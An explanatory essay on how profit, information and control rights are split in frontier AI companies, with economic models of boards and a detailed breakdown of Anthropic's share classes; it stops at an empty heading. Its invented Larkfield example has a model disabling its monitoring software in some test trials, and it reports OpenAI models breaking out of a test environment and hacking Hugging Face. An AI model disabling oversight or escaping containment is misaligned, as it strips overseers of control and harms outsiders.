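# Information Rights and Control Rights in Frontier AI Companies

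## What stakes, information rights and control rights are

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside China, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Like any company, each has rules about who profits from it, who learns what about it, and who decides what it does. Profit, information and control are separable, although people often treat them as one thing and call it ownership. They are unusually separate in AI companies, where a person can hold a very valuable stake without having any say in decisions, or sit on the board without knowing what the company's researchers found last week.

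### How a company is run

Startups typically organise as Delaware corporations because of tax, cost and investor expectations, as the legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Shares normally carry votes, which shareholders use to elect directors. The directors form a board, which appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. The executives run the rest of the business.

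A shareholder who dislikes a decision usually can't reverse it. She can vote for different directors, who may appoint a different chief executive, who may decide differently, but each step takes time and a majority. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which roughly means that they must inform themselves before they decide and must not put their own interests ahead of the company's.

Three kinds of document alter this default. The charter, which the company files with the state, creates the classes of shares and sets how many votes each class carries. The bylaws set procedures, such as how the board calls a meeting. Investor agreements are private contracts in which founders and investors make promises to each other, such as a board seat, monthly accounts, or a veto over selling the company. To know who controls a company, a person has to read all three, but outsiders can rarely see the investor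 agreements.

Founders, investors or both control most startups. Weiss explains this division of control as a way to help people with different skills, time horizons and appetites for risk trust one another enough to work together, not as a way to protect the public.

### The three holdings in an invented company

An economic stake is a claim on a company's profits or value. Examples include shares, options (rights to buy shares later at a price set in advance), and commercial contracts that pay more when the company does well. An information right is a legal or contractual right to learn about the company or inspect parts of it. A control right is a right to make, block or reverse a decision, or to choose and remove the people who make it.

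Larkfield Models is an imaginary company worth $1 billion. Its five directors will vote on Thursday whether to release a new model.

A fund owns non-voting shares worth $200 million, or 20% of Larkfield's value, and its contract entitles it to quarterly accounts. The accounts show revenue, cash and spending on computing. They contain nothing about safety tests, which Larkfield hasn't promised to report.

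An engineer ran the last safety test. In 9 of 200 trials the model switched off the software that was monitoring it, and she has read every one of those transcripts. She holds options on 0.1% of Larkfield at a price set when the company was worth $400 million, and they would bring her $600,000 today. She has no vote on the release. She has no information right either, because she sees the data through her job and her manager could end her access at any time.

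One of the directors is paid a fee, owns no shares and has a fifth of the votes. His papers for Thursday's meeting contain a launch plan and a line reading "testing complete", and he votes for release.

Suppose that fixing the fault would take three months and reduce Larkfield's value by 5%. The fund would lose $10 million, a twentieth of its holding. The engineer would lose $50,000, a twelfth of what her options are worth, because the price she must pay for the shares stays the same while their value falls. She knows about the fault but has proportionally the most to lose by raising it. The director would lose nothing and could stop the release, but he does not know about the fault.

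Giving the fund a vote would not help on Thursday, because the fund hasn't heard about the test either. Adding a sentence about the test to the director's papers might help, and it would not change who owns the shares. The director has what economists call formal authority, the legal right to decide. Whoever wrote "testing complete" had much of the real authority, or effective power over the decision.

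### Who controls the main companies

As of late 2026 control of the five companies looks like this:

- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- At Anthropic a body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, by the account in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
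- Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long had a majority of its votes by the same device.
- Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and xAI with it; he had 85.1% of the votes shortly before the company's stock market listing, a figure from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

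None of these people or bodies controls a company simply by owning most of it. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft had the slightly larger stake and appoints no directors. The Foundation could even sell out and stay in charge. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that its power comes from a special share, separate from the ones that carry its financial claim. (They belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, and they raise the point as a risk to investors.)

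A body that doesn't need a stake to have control may still hold one. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A charity with that much in one company has a reason to care about the company's value, even if every dollar goes to good causes. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, vote through a share that carries no economic rights.

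Musk holds both a stake in SpaceX and control of it, but in different proportions. Before the company's listing, pension fund overseers objected that the planned structure would give him 79% of the control with 42% of the equity. Fortune (2026) reported that, by their reading, only the class of shares Musk dominates could vote him out.

Listing on a stock exchange mostly changes what the public can learn about a company. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing without settling on a date, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its finances, risks and voting rules, but it does not have to share control.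 Anthropic warned in its filing that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

A board observer, who may attend meetings but not vote, also has information without a vote's control. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, to its own board. He is an observer on the operating company's board.

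### Why the separation matters more in frontier AI

If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients bear the harm, and most of them own no shares and never bought the product. Economists call such a harm an externality. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, goes through possible examples, from biased outputs and loss of privacy to terrorism and a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals. A stake in the company is a poor guide to such harms because its value falls only by the part of the damage that the company pays for.

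Decent shareholders often don't correct for this, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. Most of the shareholders would prefer it to stay clean, but each has such a tiny fraction of the votes that none feels responsible for the result, so they sell. Directors who want to keep their seats can see this coming, and they adopt the dirty strategy before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift, and the chapter takes its title from their argument.

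The Harvard chapter accepts that the drift occurs but disputes where it starts in AI companies. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had already weakened the power of ordinary shareholders, and that the remaining pressure came from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also have large claims on future profits. Its main evidence is Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive after the nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023. This is a striking episode but only one, and the chapter's forecast that Anthropic will also drift is an inference from incentives.

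The second difficulty is that only a small number of staff design the tests, run them, and know which results to worry about. Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, where a director neglects safety because he would rather have the money, from competence problems, where he fails to spot the danger or to deal with it well. Appointing outsiders with no stake helps with conflict, but they tend to know less than the founders sitting beside them, so it can make competence worse. A company that separates control from stakes therefore has to supply the missing knowledge some other way.

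Weiss argues that formal rights are only part of any startup's control structure, because whoever supplies its capital, computing or know-how has leverage even without votes. Anthropic's spending on computing is large enough to make this plausible. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing to SpaceX, which is also a competitor through xAI. Its large strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold non-voting shares but may still have influence.

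Weiss goes further, arguing that even guardians who want exactly what the public wants may give in to such pressure if the company would otherwise fail. That may be true, but a supplier that has built data centres for one customer also needs that customer to survive. Outsiders cannot easily see how often suppliers have used their leverage against a safety decision.

Other industries have these problems too. A chemical plant endangers its neighbours, and a drug company knows more about its pills than anyone else does. But regulators in those industries have had powers to inspect and prohibit for decades. The equivalent powers over frontier AI are newer and more limited, so more depends on how the company divides information and control rights.

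### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than the shareholders' return. Anthropic's filing describes the usual form of this duty, which is to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

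Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety first but are seldom required to, because their duty to balance the three interests doesn't rank or weight them. If Larkfield were one and its board knew about the 9 bad trials, directors who delayed the release could defend themselves by citing the public's interest. Directors who went ahead might well be able to defend themselves too, provided they had weighed the danger and had a rational case for accepting it.

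Weiss doubts that even the permission adds much. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it with long-run shareholder value, and courts rarely second-guess them. That seems right for most decisions, since an AI disaster would be bad for business. The public benefit form should matter more when directors can't make that connection, for example if they wanted to permanently abandon the company's most profitable product. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders elect the board of a public benefit corporation, as they do in an ordinary corporation. At OpenAI, however, the nonprofit that set up the for-profit business in 2019 has kept control of it and appoints its directors, and Anthropic created its trust to elect most of its board.

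OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty when they make safety and security decisions. Under terms that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated in 2025, the directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests in those decisions. How much this duty covers depends on which decisions count as safety and security decisions, and Aguilar and Bracy complain that the company's articles do not define them.

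### What counts as a safety outcome

A safety outcome is an observable decision or event that bears on risk. For example, a board might delay a release because of a test result, a committee might require a safeguard that engineers then build, or a company might report an incident or quietly weaken a commitment it made two years earlier. Outcomes can be good or bad. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

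Grades for good governance are different from stakes, information rights and control rights. In October 2026, critics of OpenAI published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which judged that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", partly because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit outside the operating company's board. The number of independent seats is relevant, but scoring it as safety assumes that more independent seats lead to safer decisions, which still needs to be tested.

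Share prices are an even less relevant measure. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose figures Lichtenberg cites, compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, companies with unequal voting shares outperformed the similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while companies with a single class underperformed them by 2.4 points. An investor deciding whether to tolerate a powerful founder might reasonably care about these returns, but they don't measure the effects on people outside the company. Price and safety can also move in opposite directions, as they would at Larkfield, where the cautious choice costs 5%.

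Real outcomes also need careful interpretation. Reported incidents may rise because there are more accidents or because people report them more openly. A delayed launch can be credited to the board only if there is evidence that the directors knew of a risk and held the model back because of it, since the delay may have had another cause, such as chips arriving late.

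## Deciding whether a stakeholder needs information, a veto or a vote

Larkfield's release might have gone differently if the director had received the test results (an information right), if the engineer could have blocked the launch (a veto), or if somebody who understood the fault had sat on the board (a vote). A veto is a control right that lets its holder refuse a release but not choose what happens instead. Economists have studied how to divide such rights since the 1980s, mostly in deals between a founder who needs money and an investor who provides it. Their models are also useful for AI companies, except when people outside the deal are harmed.

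### Decisions that nobody foresaw

Control rights are necessary because a contract can't list every situation and the right response to it. Larkfield's charter could forbid the release of any model that switches off its monitoring software in more than 1% of trials. Larkfield's model did so in 4.5%, so the rule would stop the launch. But the next model might instead persuade an engineer to switch the software off. The charter would have no clause for that, so somebody would need the right to decide whether to release the model.

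Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of books from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the printer, who owns the press, decides. The two can still agree on one, but because the printer can refuse, he gets more of the gain. A publisher who expects this has less reason to put effort into the relationship. Giving residual control to one party therefore takes it away from the other, who may invest less as a result.

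A company's board has most of the residual control, since directors decide whatever the charter and contracts leave open. A veto covers only the decisions it specifies, which is the main practical difference between a veto and a vote on the board. For example, a director votes both on selling the company and on licensing its best model to a single customer for ten years, but an investor who can veto only a sale has no say over the license.

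### Control that moves when a signal arrives

Control can shift between parties. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) considers a founder with no money and a rich investor. The investor wants only money, while the founder also gets nonmonetary benefits from the project, such as the satisfaction of running it.

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) illustrates this with a numerical example. The founder gets 10% of the cash and the investor gets the rest, but the founder would also get satisfaction worth $100 from continuing. If continuing wastes $200, the two would be better off overall if they stopped. The investor would stop, but the founder, who bears only $20 of the loss, would continue. If continuing wastes only $80, they would be better off overall if they continued, but the investor would stop because that saves her $72 and she doesn't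 share in the founder's satisfaction.

Neither the investor nor the founder should always be in control. If both can verify a signal that shows which situation they are in, such as low earnings, their contract can give control to the investor in some situations and to the founder in others. The investor needs control often enough to expect her money back. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002), a short comment on the original paper, showed that this result holds only under an additional condition.

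Bargaining can fix some bad allocations of control. When $200 is at stake and the founder is in charge, the investor could pay him between $80 and $180 to stop, and both would gain. Bargaining works less well when the investor is in charge, because the founder has no money to offer.

An AI company could use a safety signal in the same way. For example, the release decision could pass from the chief executive to a committee of independent directors once a model reaches a set score on a test of hacking ability. Hart points out that someone who expects to lose control when a financial signal arrives has a reason to manipulate it, and the same would be true of a safety signal. A manager could manipulate the signal without falsifying the score, by picking an easier test or scheduling the hard one for after the launch.

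### What venture investors actually sign

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) compared these theories with the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between December 1986 and April 1999. The table gives average shares. The figures for cash and votes assume that founders and staff meet all their targets.

| | Venture investors | Founders | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
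| Claim on cash flow | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Votes | 54% | 34% | 13% |
| Board seats | 41% | 35% | 23% |

In the first two rows, the others are employees and non-venture investors, whose share of the votes was much smaller than their share of the money, partly because unvested options carry no votes. In the third row, they are outsiders whom founders and investors choose together. These outsiders often had the deciding votes, since venture investors had a board majority in 25% of cases, founders in 14%, and neither in the other 61%.

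Contracts commonly made control depend on how the company performed. In 18% of cases, investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. One contract gave them voting control if earnings fell below an agreed figure, and another gave them a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Success reduced the investors' control in 95% of financing rounds, because their special shares became ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid.

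None of the triggers that Kaplan and Stromberg give as examples concerns harm to outsiders. The closest appears in some contracts that entitled employees to their shares when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a drug. The parties to those contracts could rely on a regulator's judgement of safety, but parties to a frontier AI contract would probably have to name an outside evaluator and agree on the test.

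The sample isn't random, because the researchers had a relationship with all 14 firms, which may have been better than average. The contracts are also decades old. They are still good evidence that experienced investors can separate money, board seats and votes when they want to, but they contain no evidence on whether any particular split makes products safer.

### When the person in charge doesn't know

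*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a board that can always overrule its managers. The board and the managers each investigate the possible projects and learn either everything or nothing about them. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. If the board is informed, it picks the project it prefers. If only the managers are informed, the board approves whatever they propose, because the managers' preferred project benefits the board on average and one chosen blindly could be much worse.

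Say that the board learns the facts itself with probability 0.2 and managers with probability 0.8. The right decision is worth 100 to the board, and the managers' favourite is worth half of that on average. Before subtracting the cost of learning, the board can expect

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 20 + 32 = 52.

Suppose a board has all the formal authority but knows enough to act only 20% of the time, while managers independently know enough 80% of the time. The board then decides 20% of the time. Managers effectively decide 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), when they know enough and the board doesn't. In the other 16%, nobody knows enough to act.

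Giving directors their own technical staff might raise the board's 0.2 to 0.6. If managers try as hard as before, the board can then expect 60 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 50 = 76, and managers decide only 32% of the time.

But managers have less reason to try to learn the facts. Their effort benefits them only when the board doesn't know the facts, and the chance of that has halved from 0.8 to 0.4. If the burden of effort rises with the square of their probability of learning the facts, that probability also halves, to 0.4, and the board can expect 60 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 68. The board still gains 16 from knowing more, so it should pay for the extra knowledge if that costs less than 16.

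The result depends on how much the board and managers disagree. If the managers' favourite were worth 90 to the board instead of 50, the same change would take the board from 77.6 down to 74.4, so it would do better uninformed. The case for an informed board is therefore strongest where the board and managers want different things, and such disagreement is presumably why anyone would want a board to oversee safety.

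The lost initiative might also matter less for some safety work than the model implies. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more checking makes people behave better. Checking that staff ran a required test is monitoring of this kind. But staff need initiative to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, and they could find fewer if the board often overrules them.

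In the basic model, an uninformed board approves whatever the managers propose because their favourite project never leaves it worse off than doing nothing. But if one of the possible projects would seriously harm the board, and the board can check the managers' evidence, it can reject every proposal until they prove that theirs isn't the harmful one. Larkfield's director, for example, could have voted no until he had seen the transcripts. Directors already have a legal right to information, and a vote or veto can give its holder another way to get it, but only if the holder is willing to say no.

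When delay is expensive, the board in the model investigates briefly and then approves. A manager who announces a launch date before testing ends therefore gains real authority without any change to the charter. Overloaded directors also lose real authority because they learn less about each matter.

Founders may even gain real control by giving up formal control. *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* (Dessein, 2004) models a founder who knows more about the project than the investor does. A founder who expects the project to succeed has little to fear from handing over control, so offering it reassures the investor, who then interferes less. This helps explain why investors in Kaplan and Stromberg's data were more likely to control companies without revenue, even though founders' advantage in knowledge was probably greatest there. An AI founder who sets up a safety body might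 win its trust in the same way, so that it interferes less. This is an extrapolation from venture capital, but it is a reason to ask how often such a body has overruled anyone. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by the same count, adjusted for proposals that people never make because they expect a refusal.

### Why reports to the board are vague

Managers who know the facts may not pass them on precisely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an informed sender's interests differ from the receiver's, in equilibrium the sender reports only which range the truth lies in.

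For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Managers know the figure and want to delay the release by that many days. The board wants ten days more but can't check what managers tell it. If the board believed exact figures, managers would understate each one by ten to get the delay they prefer, and the board would soon stop believing them. A formula in Columbia University lecture slides implies that managers can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 70. If they report "low", the board delays the release by 45 days, which is the average danger in that range plus ten. If they report "high", it delays by 95 days. The cutoff is 70 because managers who see that figure want a delay of 70 days, and either report would give them a delay that is off by 25.

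Managers could credibly use five grades if the gap were two days instead of ten, but they could convey nothing if it were 25 or more. "Low" is both the more reassuring word and the vaguer one, since it covers everything from 0 to 70. "Testing complete" is similarly reassuring and vague in the Larkfield papers. Longer reports wouldn't help, because the gap in interests would remain. A designer can narrow that gap, or require evidence that directors can check, such as transcripts, so that the board needn't rely on the managers' word.

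Managers may also avoid helping the board to find things out for itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers who are informed 80% of the time, for example, help only if the board's favourite project is worth more than 80% as much to them as their own favourite. Managers whom nobody can overrule lose nothing by sharing what they know, but that doesn't help a board that wants the information in order to overrule them.

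### Leaving and complaining

People without a vote can still leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An investor can sell her shares and an engineer can resign, and either can argue for a change first. A believable threat to leave strengthens the argument, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023. But Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. An engineer who resigns over a bad test also loses access to later test results.

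Contracts can discourage founders from leaving. About 70% of the financings in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample barred founders from joining a competitor for some time, and 41% made founders' shares vest gradually, so that founders who left early lost some of their shares. Investors want these terms so that a founder can't extract concessions by threatening to leave. The same terms would weaken a founder's threat to leave over safety.

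### When the harm falls on people outside the contract

Hart calls the sum of the founder's and the investor's gains the social surplus, which is reasonable if the project affects nobody else. In his example, continuing the project loses $80 and gives the founder $100 of satisfaction. If continuing instead earned $80, gave the founder the same satisfaction, and did $500 of damage to strangers, the founder and the investor would both continue. Moving control from one to the other, on any signal, would not change the decision.

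Bargaining doesn't protect the strangers either. Stopping would cost the founder and investor $180 between them, so the strangers should be willing to pay them to stop. But there may be millions of strangers, and they don't know they are in danger. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties are equally well informed and can renegotiate for free, and neither is true here. The strangers also can't protect themselves by leaving the deal, because they were never part of it.

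The arithmetic about informed boards also changes, because the 100 and the 50 are values to the board. If directors count only the company's profit, raising 0.2 to 0.6 gives them more power to pursue it. They might still delay a dangerous release to protect the company's reputation. Beyond that, better information protects outsiders only if directors take harm to outsiders into account, whether from conviction, legal duty or fear of being sued.

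Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that liability for harm to third parties should take account of who has real authority, so that a director or lender who oversees only a few activities would be liable for more of the damage. They also warn that heavy liability may lead companies to split themselves up to escape it. A company also can't pay in full for a disaster that costs more than its assets are worth.

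### Matching rights to stakeholders

Information is often enough for people who can already act on it by voting, selling or resigning. A veto suits someone who can recognise a particular kind of bad decision before it happens and has little to gain from blocking good ones. Decisions that nobody can list in advance need a vote, and the voter needs a source of facts independent of the people she is supposed to check. The table applies these criteria to the main stakeholders. It is based on the models and on venture contracts, so its advice about safety is inference.

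| Stakeholder | Right that suits | Reason | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small investor | Information | She can sell if she dislikes what she learns | The reports cover only money, or the buyer of her shares cares less than she did |
| Large investor or computing supplier | Information, and a veto over a few listed actions | It has a lot to lose from those actions | It uses the veto to extract better terms, or the company finds a route that isn't on the list |
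| Safety staff | A direct line to the board, and perhaps power to pause a release until directors see the evidence | They learn of faults first | They stay quiet to protect their jobs or shares, or managers give them easier tests to run |
| Independent director | A vote, with technical help of her own | She has to decide cases that nobody foresaw | She is short of time or facts and approves what managers propose |
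| Committee that takes over at a danger threshold | Control that depends on a test result | Managers keep routine decisions and lose the risky ones | Managers delay the test or choose one that the model will pass |
| Mission guardian | Power to appoint and remove directors, plus information | It can count harm that investors and founders ignore | It trusts the founders too much, or learns of the danger too late |
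| People who might be harmed | A guardian or regulator to act for them, and a right to sue | They can't bargain, vote or leave | Their representative comes to share the company's interests, or the damage exceeds what the company can pay |

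## Working out who holds the votes

A founder who has decided who should have a vote still has to write share terms that give those people votes. An analyst or attorney general looking at an existing company starts with the share terms and works out who holds the votes. Both need more than a headline figure such as "the founders control 50.1%", because a percentage like that usually applies to only some decisions.

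### Counting in five steps

1. List every class of shares and how many of each exist. Leave out options that nobody has exercised, since they carry no votes yet.
2. Note how many votes each share carries, and on which matters. Some classes vote on everything, some on nothing, and some on a short list.
3. For every seat on the board, find out who elects the director, who can remove her, and whether anyone occupies the seat now.
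4. Find out who can change each of these rights. A Delaware company normally amends its charter in two stages, with the board proposing a change and the shareholders approving it. A class of shares usually gets a separate vote on a change that would harm its own rights.
5. Look for whatever ends the right, such as a fixed date, the holder's death or the sale of the shares. Lawyers call such a clause a sunset.

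Even a careful count can miss rights set out in private agreements. As the pseudonymous writer loops explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required either 61% of the directors or one particular investor-elected director to approve certain matters, and those matters were listed in a secret agreement.

### Turning shares into votes

Suppose Larkfield has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million of them, which carry ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. She has 100 million votes to their 90 million, so she holds 52.6% of the votes with 10% of the equity.

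The same sum works for any company of this kind. A holder with a fraction s of the shares, each carrying k votes, has this share of the votes:

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

The numerator is her votes, and the denominator is her votes plus one for each of the other shares. She has a majority when ks is greater than 1 − s, or equivalently when s is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of the equity, and with twenty it is 4.8%.

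Non-voting shares further reduce the equity a founder needs for a majority of the votes. The fund's 20 million Larkfield shares carry no votes, so the other holders have only 70 million votes and the founder has 58.8% of the total. If non-voting shares make up a fraction n of the company, she needs just over (1 − n)/(k + 1) of the equity, which is 7.3% at Larkfield.

A founder can still lose this kind of majority. If Larkfield sells more than 30 million new one-vote shares, the other holders can outvote her. She could also lose it by selling her shares or giving them away, because high-vote shares usually turn into one-vote shares when they change hands. If she gave half of hers to charity, she would have 50 million votes against the other holders' 75 million, or 40% of the total.

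### Anthropic's five classes

Neither of these things can deprive Anthropic's founders of their majority, because most of their votes don't depend on how many shares they own. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October before listing, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes together | Yes |
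| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general votes | None |

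The Class F share has however many votes it takes to make up 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carry 9 billion votes, Class F carries slightly more than 9 billion. The November offering came to 1.127 billion Class A shares, according to Anthropic (2026), and about 1.1 billion of them were new. When the company issued the new shares, Class F automatically gained about 1.1 billion votes.

The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board, and five other co-founders. A majority of the members decides how the LLC votes, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic from the start and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

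If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains. Suppose that three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%. Class F then also divides 60–40, and the proposal passes. A split among the founders therefore lets Class A holders decide, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences first, but a faction that expects Class A holders to agree with it has less reason to compromise.

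A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the other members can remove a founder for "cause", according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Founder LLC's share keeps 50.1% of the general votes as the membership shrinks. If three members remained and decisions still took a majority, two people would direct more than half of the general votes.

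Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. According to the Reuters story, successors count as well, so the class might outlast the original seven founders. According to another Reuters story, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms when Class F lapses. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because shareholders can replace only about a third of the board in any year. Class A holders would then decide general votes, but they couldn't take over the board, because the trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

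### Electing the board and winning shareholder votes

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the Class F and Class A shares together fill the other three, so in practice the founders choose those three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as though both were percentages of the same vote, since they apply to different decisions.

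If the trust's four directors wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, they could dismiss him by a simple majority of the board, even if the other three directors objected. The founders could win any ordinary shareholder vote on the dismissal, but that would neither reinstate him nor remove the trust's directors. If the founders wanted to sell Anthropic to a competitor, the trust's directors could stop the sale, because Delaware's usual rules require the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The founders could also stop a sale that the board favours by voting it down. At a shareholder meeting, the founders alone can defeat a request from investors for a report on AI risk.

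Executives make most decisions about whether to release a model, under the board's supervision, and several of the most senior executives are founders. None of these votes is about a release. The trust has no authority over daily management, and shareholders don't approve products. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial interests and the mission conflict. On paper, the trust's four directors can block a decision if they agree and find out about it in time.

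In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as Class F lasts, and reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust with the employees' help. This is a plausible reading of where real authority lies, but it doesn't mean the founders can outvote the trust's directors on the board.

A right to fill most of the board's seats also doesn't guarantee a majority of the sitting directors. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of the four seats that would have given it a majority, according to loops. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties.

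The same account shows that investors gave up control of a board seat in the listing. Holders of preferred shares, the special shares that private investors buy, had elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Class F and Class A voters now fill that seat, and the founders have enough votes to decide on their own who gets it.

Another odd result of the listing is that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because the trust it set up to be independent elects most of the board. This status exempts Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee.

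### What the founders own

According to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares at the end of September 2026, including some options they could soon exercise. They sold 23.6 million of these in the offering, leaving about 1.66 billion as the numerator of the fraction.

There are two reasonable choices for the denominator: shares outstanding, which already exist, and the fully diluted count, which also includes shares the company has promised through options and similar awards. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, takes a figure of 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering from the final prospectus. The banks running the offering then bought another 147 million, bringing the total to about 13.4 billion. The fully diluted count is more than 18 billion.

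The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98% and still have a say over Class F. The table assumes the pledge applies to all their remaining shares and values them at about $85 each, the price on the day after trading began.

| | Founders' shares | Share of outstanding stock | Share of fully diluted stock | Value | General votes from Class F |
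|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the offering | 1.66 billion | 12.4% | about 9% | $141 billion | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | 332 million | 2.5% | 1.8% | $28 billion | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | 33 million | 0.25% | 0.2% | $2.8 billion | 50.1% |

If the founders held ordinary ten-vote shares instead of Class F, the formula would give them 59% of the votes with 12.4% of the equity. After the pledge, with 2.5% of the equity, they would have 20% of the votes, and would need about 39 votes a share to keep 50.1%. The founders would therefore have a majority today without Class F, but would lose it by honouring the pledge.

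The founders currently have more than 50.1% of the votes because they also vote their Class A shares. They own 12.4% of all shares, and Amazon's non-voting shares make up 14.6% of the outstanding stock, so the founders must hold at least 14.5% of Class A. Those shares add about seven percentage points to their vote if all seven founders vote together.

Giving shares away would also reduce the founders' losses from being cautious. Suppose a delayed release cut Anthropic's value by 5%, or $57 billion. The founders would lose about $7 billion between them today, or $1 billion each. After giving away the pledged shares, they would lose $1.4 billion, or $200 million each. That should make delay easier to accept, although $200 million is still a lot of money, and people who have promised their shares to charities may care about the price on the charities' behalf. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Here’s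 who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026) that the pledge is voluntary and not legally binding. To ensure that the founders' financial interest shrank, a designer would have to write that into the terms of Class F.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

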